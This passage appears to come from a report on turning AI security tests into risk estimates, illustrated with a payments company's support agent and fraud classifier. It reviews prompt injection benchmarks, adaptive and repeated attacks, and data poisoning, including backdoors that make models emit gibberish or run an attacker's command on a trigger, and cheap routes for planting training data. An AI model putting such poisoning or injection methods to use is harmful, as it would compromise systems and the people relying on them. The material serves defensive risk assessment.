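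Measurement can fail even when the quantities match. Ten of the 160 prompts supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering them would clearly have broken the rules in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. A high success rate on such prompts is not evidence of danger. Srivastava and colleagues similarly point out that testers of a bank's chatbot learn little from questions unrelated to banking.

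The judge's mistakes matter too. If α is the true success probability, the rate that a test will show on average is:

Expected rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured failure rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system's responses.

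False positives distort the measured success rate most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks but also marks 2% of failed ones as successes. The expected measured rate is then 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded successes are mistakes. In scenario A, the payments company can avoid most of this problem by checking whether money left a test account, which doesn't require interpreting the agent's wording.

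### Prompt injection results from 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with results from a prompt injection benchmark designed by Gray Swan, a security company. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces those results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports Anthropic's own test of the model as a browser agent, which reads and acts on web pages. In December Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the prompt injection figures.

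| Model | Tester | Attempts and safeguards | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser agent (May) | Anthropic | Per attempt, safeguards off | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Same | Anthropic | Same, safeguards on | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, browser agent (July) | Anthropic | 129 scenarios, in Anthropic's own software | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's benchmark, published by Anthropic | 1 attempt | 0.2% | Schneier |
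| Same | Same | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | Schneier |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Same | Up to 15 attempts | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon (December) | Gray Swan | Up to 15 attempts | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (December) | Gray Swan | Up to 15 attempts | 94.3% | iAfrica |

In the May figures for Opus 4.8, safeguards reduced successful attacks from nearly one in three attempts to one in 200. A company that reaches a model through its own software may not get the developer's safeguards, so it should find out which of the two rates is closer to what it would see in its own setup.

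OpenAI reports its results differently. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says the company announced in October that GPT-6 Sol had a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, where the instructions are in outside content such as a web page. A score of 97.13% implies that 2.87% of cases failed. That figure should be compared with either Opus 5's 0.2% or its 2.0%, depending on how many attempts each case allowed. The choice of attacks also matters. VentureBeat points out that in April OpenAI had tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5, on attacks that it already knew.

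Gray Swan's tests are more independent than a developer's own, though the company has commercial ties to the industry. Gray Swan (2026) states that it funds its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control, but it also runs private evaluations for AI laboratories and developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so that result shows no sign of favouritism. The December results used version 2.0 of the benchmark, so Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% can be reliably ranked against the 2.0% that Opus 5 achieved in July only if both models faced the same attacks.

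A test built around office work gave much worse results. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight models in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every leading model failed in most of them. The work comes from Alice, which sells AI security and has an interest in alarming results. Still, the 2% and the more than 50% could both be right, because the tests can differ in their scenarios, attacks, number of attempts and definition of failure.

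A benchmark helps the payments company choose between suppliers' models when the same tester has run them all under the same conditions. It is a poor substitute for testing the support agent itself, which has its own instructions, access to refunds and whatever safeguards the company has switched on.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a system against a fixed set of attacks measures their average success rate. A real attacker can see which attempts fail, change them and keep whatever works. Suppose one stored attack in a hundred succeeds against the support agent. The measured success rate is 1%, but a fraudster who finds that attack can reuse it and may succeed nearly every time until somebody notices.

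Fixed sets of attacks also become less informative over time, because developers can train their models against well-known attacks. A low attack success rate may then show only that the model has learned to resist those particular attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they score too well for the tests to reveal much. OpenAI responded by training a separate model, GPT-Red, to search for new attacks.

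In 2025 researchers retested published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and broke many whose designers had reported low attack success rates. Adapted attacks also did better than ready-made ones in the later PIPETTE experiment, though the effect was smaller. Help Net Security reports that ready-made attacks succeeded on average in fewer than 0.5% of attempts against models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 test tasks. Part of that difference comes from the number of tries, and part from the choice of tasks, because the researchers picked the 40 for their known weakness to simple attacks.

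A large collection of attacks may contain few distinct techniques. In the same study, two automated tools searched for attacks on a small model. PISmith found 7,132 that worked and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with methods not used in the training. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of the 40 tasks and the other copy on 11. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked. Forty tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried. A supplier that claims to have tested "thousands of attacks" should therefore also report how many different techniques those attacks used.

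Human testers are still useful because they invent techniques. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a team that includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, analysed a public contest in which participants tried to hijack agents through planted instructions. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%.

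The contest also required attackers to hide the hijacking from the agent's user. A fraudster who writes to the support agent has no such user to deceive, so the contest's definition of success is stricter than scenario A needs. Less skilled participants also lower the average. In contest figures on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, about a quarter of participants (1,179 of 4,508) account for all 157,308 successful breaks. For a company worried about professional criminals, the best participants' results are therefore a better guide than the average.

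### Sampling error

Even a perfectly designed test produces slightly different results each time it is run. Suppose the payments company's testers send 400 emails, each containing a different attack, to a copy of the support agent with its normal safeguards on, and 4 obtain a false refund. The attack success rate is 1%, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well, is about 0.3% to 2.5%. If the true rate were 2.5%, only about one test in 40 would produce 4 or fewer successes.

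The top of that range is more than eight times the bottom, and this uncertainty carries over to every later figure that depends on the test. More testing narrows the range slowly. With 16 successes in 1,600 attempts, the estimate is still 1% and the range is about 0.6% to 1.6%.

Small changes in a low rate are hard to detect. If the company adds a filter and a second test of 400 emails produces 1 success, the measured rate has fallen by three-quarters. But the new interval runs from almost zero to 1.4%, so the filter may have had no effect.

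A result of zero also leaves uncertainty about the true rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore rule out rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but the true rate could still be about 2.3% of scenarios, even if the 129 are a fair sample of the situations the agent will meet.

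All these intervals assume that the attempts are independent, but rewordings of the same attack are not. If the 400 emails had consisted of 10 attacks in 40 versions each, and results within each group had a correlation of 0.1, the test would carry about as much information as 82 independent emails, and the interval would be roughly twice as wide. Similarly, the contest with 272,000 attempts used 41 scenarios, so it gives a precise average for those scenarios but much weaker evidence about others.

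Adaptive testing makes this problem worse, because a tester who learns from each failure makes attempts that depend on one another. Each whole campaign then counts as one trial. If the company pays for 20 separate campaigns and none succeeds, the true success rate per campaign could still be as high as 14%. Campaigns cost far more than single emails, so few companies will run enough of them to get a precise figure. The payments company could reasonably use its 400 emails to estimate the success rate for opportunists who try once, and a handful of campaigns to see whether a determined fraudster gets through at all. The interval of 0.3% to 2.5% applies only to the opportunists.

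## Turning test results into a yearly number of loss events

The payments company has measured an attack success rate of 1% on its support agent, but it cannot work out from that rate alone how many false refunds to expect. It could expect one success in ten years if fraudsters sent the agent 10 attack emails a year, or 100 successes a year if they sent 10,000. The company also needs to know how many tries each fraudster gets and how often staff notice a false refund in time to stop it.

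### Success and detection

Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a way to get from robustness tests to operational risk. They start from two equations:

- Operational risk = probability of damage × cost of the damage
- Probability of damage = probability that an attack succeeds × probability that it goes undetected, given that it succeeds

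The detection rate has to come only from successful attacks, because they may be easier or harder to spot than attacks that fail.

To estimate the probability of damage, Klemenc and Trittenbach simulate an attacker. One of their examples is an upload filter that blocks copyright-protected images. For each image in a sample that the filter blocks, the simulation does the following:

1. It runs every attack that such an attacker could use, given their access to the model.
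2. It keeps the altered images that get past the filter.
3. It picks the one with the smallest change.
4. It checks whether a detector, such as a human moderator, notices the change.

The probability of damage is the share of images for which the attacker's chosen version gets past both the filter and the moderator. The attacker cannot consult the moderator, so they choose the smallest change that gets past the filter, assuming that small changes attract less notice. The tests use real attacks rather than random noise, which would be simpler but would understate the risk because a competent attacker searches for changes that work.

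Step 4 is slow if a person has to inspect every image, and each new model would need another round of inspections. Klemenc and Trittenbach therefore replace the moderator with a curve that gives the chance of missing a change of a given size. An operator estimates the curve once for each application and reuses it for every model. The estimate is then:

Probability of damage = (1/N) × Σ u(dᵢ)

Here N is the number of inputs, dᵢ is the size of the smallest change found that makes the model err on input i, and u(d) is the probability that a change of size d goes undetected. Inputs on which every attack fails add nothing to the sum.

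In the hypothetical test of the fraud classifier, 180 of 900 blocked payments got through when testers changed the amount by up to 10%, and another 270 needed a change of 10% to 30%. Suppose payment reviewers miss 80% of the smaller changes and 40% of the larger ones. The attack success rate is 50%, but the probability of damage is (180 × 0.8 + 270 × 0.4) / 900, or 28%.

This shortcut works only if the size of a change predicts whether anyone notices it. That is plausible for images but less so for payments, where a reviewer may find a new delivery address more suspicious than a different amount. The shortcut does not work for emails, so the company has to measure directly how often its staff stop an attack that has succeeded against the support agent.

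Klemenc and Trittenbach tried the method on four image classifiers, using 200 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They ran three attack methods at eight settings each. The table also gives ordinary attack success rates at two perturbation sizes.

| Model | Estimated probability of damage | Attack success rate, limit 2/255 | Attack success rate, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
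| Baseline | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Whether Engstrom-Robust or Rice-Overfit looks safer depends on which of the two success rates is used. The estimated probability of damage combines changes of every size, so it does not require choosing a limit, but the two estimates, 0.43 and 0.44, are too close to show which is safer with only 200 images.

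A more serious limitation is that the experiments had no real detector. Klemenc and Trittenbach used the average vulnerability of the four models instead, so a change large enough to fool most of them counted as easy to detect. Adding a fifth model to the comparison would therefore alter all four results. The figures can rank these models, as they intended, but a figure such as 0.33 is not suitable for multiplying by a cost in dollars.

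They also assume that the cost of damage is constant. This does not affect the ranking when an operator is choosing between models for the same job, but it can badly distort a total. Suppose that the support agent approves equal numbers of false refunds of $50 and $500, and that staff miss half of the small ones but only a tenth of the large ones. Multiplying the average miss rate of 30% by the average refund of $275 gives a loss of $82.50 per approval. The true average loss is $37.50, because the refunds that staff miss are mostly small.

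The equations give an average loss per attack, so a yearly figure also requires the number of attacks per year. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) simulates this number for each year by drawing it from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. It then draws a separate loss for each successful attack instead of assuming a constant cost.

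Repeated attempts need separate treatment. In Klemenc and Trittenbach's paper, the attacker experiments in private and submits only the best image, so the moderator has one chance to catch it. A fraudster who probes a live support agent has to send every failed attempt to the company, which gives the company more chances to detect the fraud.

### Repeated attempts

If each of k tries succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

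For scenario A, the company assumes 12 campaigns a year. In each, a fraudster sends 50 emails, and each email has a 1% chance of obtaining a false refund. All 50 fail with probability 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so 39.5% of campaigns succeed at least once. Staff stop half of the successful campaigns before any money leaves. The expected number of loss events is therefore:

12 × 39.5% × 50% = 2.4 a year

In FAIR's terms, the threat event frequency is 12 and the susceptibility is about 20%, which is 20 times the measured attack success rate. A campaign counts as one loss event even if the fraudster reuses an email that worked. The extra refunds make the event more expensive.

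The expected number of loss events depends heavily on how many tries an attacker gets. If the company blocked each sender after 10 emails, and fraudsters did not open new accounts, only 9.6% of campaigns would succeed and the company could expect 0.6 loss events a year. The same arithmetic applies to classifiers. Camacho and colleagues use a robustness test to estimate the chance that a defence fails, so 93% accuracy under attack becomes a 7% chance of failure. An attacker with 10 independent tries would then have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

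Sampling error in the test makes the yearly estimate uncertain, even if the 12 campaigns and the 50% detection rate are exactly right. The 95% interval for the success rate was 0.27% to 2.54%, which gives each campaign a chance of success of about 13% to 72% and implies 0.8 to 4.3 loss events a year.

The formula also requires every email in every campaign to have the same chance of success. Suppose instead that one campaign in ten uses a method that works on 10% of emails, and the other nine use methods that never work. The average success rate over all emails is still 1%. A campaign with the working method has a 99.5% chance of success, but only one in ten uses it, so the company should expect only 0.6 loss events a year.

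As with the jailbreaking prompts, unequal chances lower the result for a given average rate, but learning raises it. If a fraudster's chance of success starts at 1% per email and doubles after every ten emails, nearly every campaign succeeds.

| Assumption about the 50 emails | Campaigns with at least one success | Loss events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every email has a 1% chance | 39.5% | 2.4 |
| One campaign in ten has a 10% chance per email, the rest have none | 9.9% | 0.6 |
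| The chance starts at 1% and doubles after every ten emails | 96% | 5.8 |

The company's test cannot distinguish these cases, because the testers sent 400 different emails once each and did not revise them after a failure. To tell the cases apart, the company would have to group the emails by method and send several for each method, in addition to running the campaigns in which testers adapt.

Jailbreaking research offers a way to predict results over thousands of tries when some requests are more likely to succeed than others. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), each harmful request follows the formula on its own, but the average over many requests follows a power law if enough of them have a tiny chance of success per try. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the pattern is so regular.

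Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to predict the effect of many tries from a few. They assume that the chances of success per try follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They estimate its shape from n tries per request and then extrapolate to N:

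Success after N tries = 1 − (1 − success after n tries) × (n/N)^α

The parameter α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests have a close to zero chance of succeeding on any one try. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the share that has not succeeded is predicted to fall from 40% to 16% after 1,000 tries, which gives a predicted success rate of 84%.

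Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which put each request's measured rate into the independence formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. It mostly underestimated success, because it predicted a zero chance of success for any request that had failed all 100 tries.

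The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters did worse than a specially trained attack on the first try but better by the 15th. A buyer who compares models on single attempts could therefore choose the wrong one for a system that attackers can query freely.

If the chance of success per try varied between the company's campaigns according to a beta distribution with an average of 1% and an α of 0.1, about 17% of campaigns would succeed, and the company could expect 1.0 loss events a year. But the α values from the experiments apply only to the requests, attacks and models tested, so the company would have to estimate its own. The method also treats tries as independent, so it does not account for a fraudster who learns from failures.

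### Failures too rare to appear in a test

In scenario A, fraudsters send 600 emails a year, not many more than the 400 in the test. The supplier of the underlying model has a harder problem, because its model may answer billions of queries after being tested on only a few thousand. A failure that never appeared in the test could then occur every day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a team mostly from Anthropic, forecast such failures from small tests. They estimate a separate failure probability for each query, for example by sampling many answers to it. If each of n queries gets one answer, the probability of at least one failure is:

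1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula, except that the probabilities can differ. Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the forecast focuses on those. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer queries.

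For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. The base-10 logarithms are −4 and −3, so a tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm's magnitude by a quarter. Two more tenfold increases at the same rate give −2.25 and about −1.69. The forecast is therefore 0.56% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

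Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Their forecasts of the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment were less precise, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20, when made from 1,000 queries. That may be good enough to warn a developer about a problem, but someone setting a budget needs to distinguish an expected loss of $10,000 from one of $200,000.

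These forecasts also assume that deployment will bring the same kinds of query as the test and that attackers will not adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) considers tests that miss a rare kind of query. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. Extrapolating from the common prompts cannot reliably show what the rare ones do. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. They counted a response as a failure only if it began with an offensive word, but a loss estimate that was too low in the same way would be costly.

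One solution is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The payments company could not do the same because it rents its model.

Another approach makes failures more common during the test and then corrects for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activity and collect its harmful answers. They weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's failure rate is 0.01%. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling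 with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) pursues the same idea with agents in mind, since a one-in-a-billion failure could happen often if a billion people ran agents continuously.

Angell and colleagues repeated unaltered harmful requests many more times than Chouldechova and colleagues had with Llama 2. Of 313 requests to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% produced a harmful answer when the model gave only its most likely answer, and 74.0% produced at least one harmful answer when it gave 10,000 varied answers to each request. With that many answers, a judge that wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would produce a figure of 63% even if every answer were harmless.

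Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals and answer probabilities, so the supplier has to do it. The payments company can ask for the results, but the results will not cover its own instructions and refund tools unless the supplier includes them in the test.

### Attackers who choose their targets

Fraudsters respond to defences, but multiplying 12 campaigns by a susceptibility of 20% assumes that the number of campaigns doesn't depend on them. If the company installs a filter that cuts the success rate per email from 1% to 0.2%, expected loss events from 12 campaigns of 50 emails fall from 2.4 to 0.6 a year. But fraudsters who notice the change might send 250 emails per campaign, returning the figure to 2.4. They might also switch to poisoning the fraud classifier, or move to a competitor with weaker defences. Threat event frequency therefore depends partly on susceptibility,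 and an estimate that holds the frequency fixed can overstate or understate a control's value.

Adversarial risk analysis deals with this objection by modelling the attacker's decision. The analyst assumes that attackers see the defences and choose the action with the highest expected benefit. Nobody knows exactly what attackers want or believe, so the analyst represents their goals and beliefs with probability distributions, draws a set of values at random and works out the attacker's best choice. The analyst repeats this many times, and the share of draws in which the attacker picks this company is the estimated probability that it will be the target.

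Camacho and colleagues apply the method to a firm that rents out self-driving cars and has two competitors. A criminal gang wants customer data to sell and can attack any of the three firms, with an average of three potential attacks a year. Under the assumed distributions, a successful attack on the undefended firm yields 330 records on average, worth about €33,000, compared with about €30,000 from a competitor. If the firm buys a module that protects its cars' AI against manipulated inputs, the average value falls to €18,000, and a competitor usually becomes the more attractive target.

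A cyberterrorist group that wants notoriety faces a similar choice. It expects an attack on one of the firm's systems to succeed 75% of the time without the module and 15% with it, compared with an average of 50% for competitors. The module therefore reduces both the number of attacks on the firm and the share that succeed.

The best set of controls within the firm's budget combined the module, basic insurance, and a package for patching and intrusion detection. It cost €2,300 and cut the 95% value at risk from €1.32 million to about €60,000. Most of this improvement probably has little to do with attackers' choices, because the patching package stops nearly all denial-of-service attacks, which the model treats as indiscriminate. These attacks block access to the cars, and the model assumes an average of 32 a year. Without new defences, about 90% of them get through, at an average financial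 loss of €21,000 each, or roughly €600,000 a year in total.

The example therefore shows how the method works more than how accurate it is. Many of the inputs came from two experts on the team, and the paper does not compare its predicted choices with those of real attackers. A gang that chooses targets out of habit, or does not know the targets' defences, would behave differently.

The payments company can simplify the calculation considerably by assuming that a fraudster stops after one refund of $500. With present defences, a campaign pays out about 20% of the time, for an average of $99 per campaign. With the filter, it pays out 4.8% of the time, for an average of $24. If the cost of running a campaign is spread evenly between $10 and $70 across fraudsters, all 12 campaigns are profitable now, but only 23% would be with the filter. That leaves about 2.8 campaigns and 0.13 loss events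 a year, compared with 0.6 loss events if the company assumed that the number of campaigns stayed at 12.

The range of $10 to $70 is a guess, and the result would change if fraudsters could cheaply send more emails. The company therefore uses 12 campaigns and 2.4 loss events a year for its present defences. When it considers a new control, it recalculates on the assumption that fraudsters stay, leave or try harder, and checks whether the control is worth buying in each case.

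## Data poisoning: measuring exposure, effect and time to detection

The payments company can test its support agent by attacking it, but a similar test of the finished fraud classifier could easily miss scenario B. The fraud ring tampers with the labels before the classifier learns from them, and the poisoned classifier may still score well on ordinary payments. The company therefore has to estimate who can add to its training data, how many false labels would change the classifier's behaviour, and how long the change would go unnoticed.

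### Where poisoned data can enter

A language model learns from a huge amount of text during pretraining, then is adapted to particular tasks with smaller sets of examples during fine-tuning. An attacker can poison either stage. Poison can also enter through users' feedback and labels, a model that the company downloads, or documents and memory that a system looks up while running.

| Route | Who can write to it | Where the payments company is exposed |
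|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data from the web | Anyone who can publish a page, edit a public one or post a comment | Support agent, through its supplier |
| Fine-tuning sets | Staff and contractors who write the examples | Support agent, through its supplier |
| User feedback and labels | Users, and anyone who controls their accounts | Fraud classifier, every week |
| Downloaded models | Whoever trained the model or can publish under that name | Not exposed, because it rents its model |
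| Documents and memory | Anyone whose text the system stores or indexes | Order details that shops submit and the support agent looks up |

The company can check only the labels and order details itself. For the rest, it has to ask its supplier where the training data came from. Similarly, a company that downloads a model can use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, to confirm that it has the file the publisher released, but it can't tell from the hash whether the training data were clean.

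### What to measure

The cost of placing the data is the money and effort an attacker spends to get poisoned items into the training set. The share of data with verified origin is the share that the company can trace to a known source and show to be unaltered. For fraud reports, this could be the share that the cardholder's bank has independently confirmed.

The effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned items or on their share of the data, and a test should record both. The trigger success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. In Scenario B, the targeted kind of payment acts as the trigger, in place of a secret phrase. If a copy of the classifier trained with 300 false labels lets through 80% of the targeted payments, and the ordinary classifier lets through 10%, the poison accounts for 70 percentage points. The loss of accuracy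 on clean data measures the poison's effect on all other inputs. A competent attacker keeps this loss close to zero, so a small loss is weak evidence that a model is safe.

A certified bound is a proof that changing n training items cannot alter a particular decision. One way to get one is to divide the data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. A false label then affects only the model whose part contains it. If 70 of 101 models vote to block a payment, 19 false labels can at worst reduce the majority to 51 against 50, so the company still blocks the payment, but 20 could reverse the decision. This guarantee holds however clever the attacker is, but each model learns from only about 1% of the data, so ordinary accuracy would probably fall. The method would also be of little use against a ring that can file hundreds of false reports.

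Time to detection runs from the day the poisoned model goes into use until somebody recognises the poisoning. Time to restore runs from then until a clean model replaces the poisoned one.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether larger models take more poisoned documents to corrupt. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers), and the larger ones were generally trained on proportionally more clean text. Each model's training data also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

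The team measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicated noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work reliably at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

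Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In an earlier experiment that they cite, by Wan and colleagues, 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words as negative.

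However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

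In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and included the later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was one that occurs naturally in users' requests, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker has to plant. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, since poisoned and clean models of that size averaged 58.5% and 58.3% after pretraining.

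The amount of poison mattered more here. In one series of runs with the rare string, the success rate fell from 20.0% with about 500,000 poisoned documents to 1.4% with 2,500. A run with about 50,000 scored only 0.8%, so the figures at the low end are noisy. We therefore cannot safely assume a threshold of 250 documents for every backdoor. This experiment also cannot settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters, because Hu and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of text.

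For an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with different shares of poison and measured the damage on clean text. Their results approximately follow a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a were 0.5, for example, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original value would cut Δ to a tenth. In the experiments, a varied with the size of the model and the length of training.

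### Why a fixed count changes the estimate

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. At the average document length in Souly and colleagues' experiment, that share would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest, so a large dataset would give a developer some protection. If the attacker needs 250 documents for either model, adding clean data gives no protection, and a larger dataset may even help the attacker because it draws on more sources that outsiders can alter.

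An assessor who accepts the fixed count should therefore not lower the chance of successful poisoning just because a dataset is large. Spot checks become less useful as the dataset grows. If 100 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 0.25% chance of containing any of them. Filters have to be almost perfect, because one that removes 99% of poisoned documents still lets through 250 from an attacker who plants 25,000.

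The payments company cannot use 250 as its threshold, because its fraud classifier is not a language model. The effect of false labels on one kind of payment depends on how many genuine labels that kind has, so a fraud ring might need very few false labels for a rare kind of purchase and thousands for a common one. The company can estimate its own threshold by retraining copies of the classifier with 50, 100, 200 and 400 false labels and recording how many targeted payments each copy lets through.

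### What it costs to place the data

Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mostly by access to data that a developer would actually use, so the number of documents may not be their main problem. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, for less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each of the ten datasets they studied. For LAION-400M, that was about 40,000 images. Many image datasets of the time were lists of web addresses rather than collections of files, and some of the addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed. Anyone who bought such a domain could change what later users of the dataset downloaded.

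To see what such control could achieve, the team altered 1,000 images in its own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The team had picked images with suitable captions, on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The $60 figure is therefore a minimum price for access, not for a working attack.

The datasets also had almost no protection against altered images. Only two old collections of faces came with hashes of the image files, and nearly all download tools skipped the hash check. A company that counted those images as "verified" would therefore have overstated the share of images with verified origin. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks.

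The team searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used the method and found none. The low price showed that an attack was possible, but it was not an estimate of how often to expect one.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments posted on ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance that a planted comment would end up in a training set by multiplying three rates:

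0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

About 3.4% of sampled pages had comments. When the team simulated planting text there, 71.9% of it survived text-extraction software, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the language and quality filters. An attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 documents through.

That figure gives about an even chance of reaching 250. If every page were independent, trying 220,000 pages would raise the chance above 99%. But similar comments are likely to pass or fail the same filters together, so a real campaign might place thousands of documents or none.

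Poison that reaches the training set may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their largest model preferred the favoured company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived fine-tuning much better, perhaps because clean examples are more likely to contradict a general preference than a response to one specific trigger.

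### Poisoned documents and agent memory

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems look up documents before answering. A planted document can affect such a system without influencing the model's training, but the system has to retrieve it. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) therefore separates the search from the answer. A planted document can do harm by pushing a genuine one out of the search results, even if the model ignores any instructions in the planted one.

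*GuardRAG* (2026) measures a filter by the share of retrieved poisoned documents it removes and the share of clean ones it removes by mistake. The second share is comparable to an agent's false refusals. If a filter removes 9 of 10 poisoned documents but also 2% of 990 clean ones, about 20 of the 29 documents it removes are clean.

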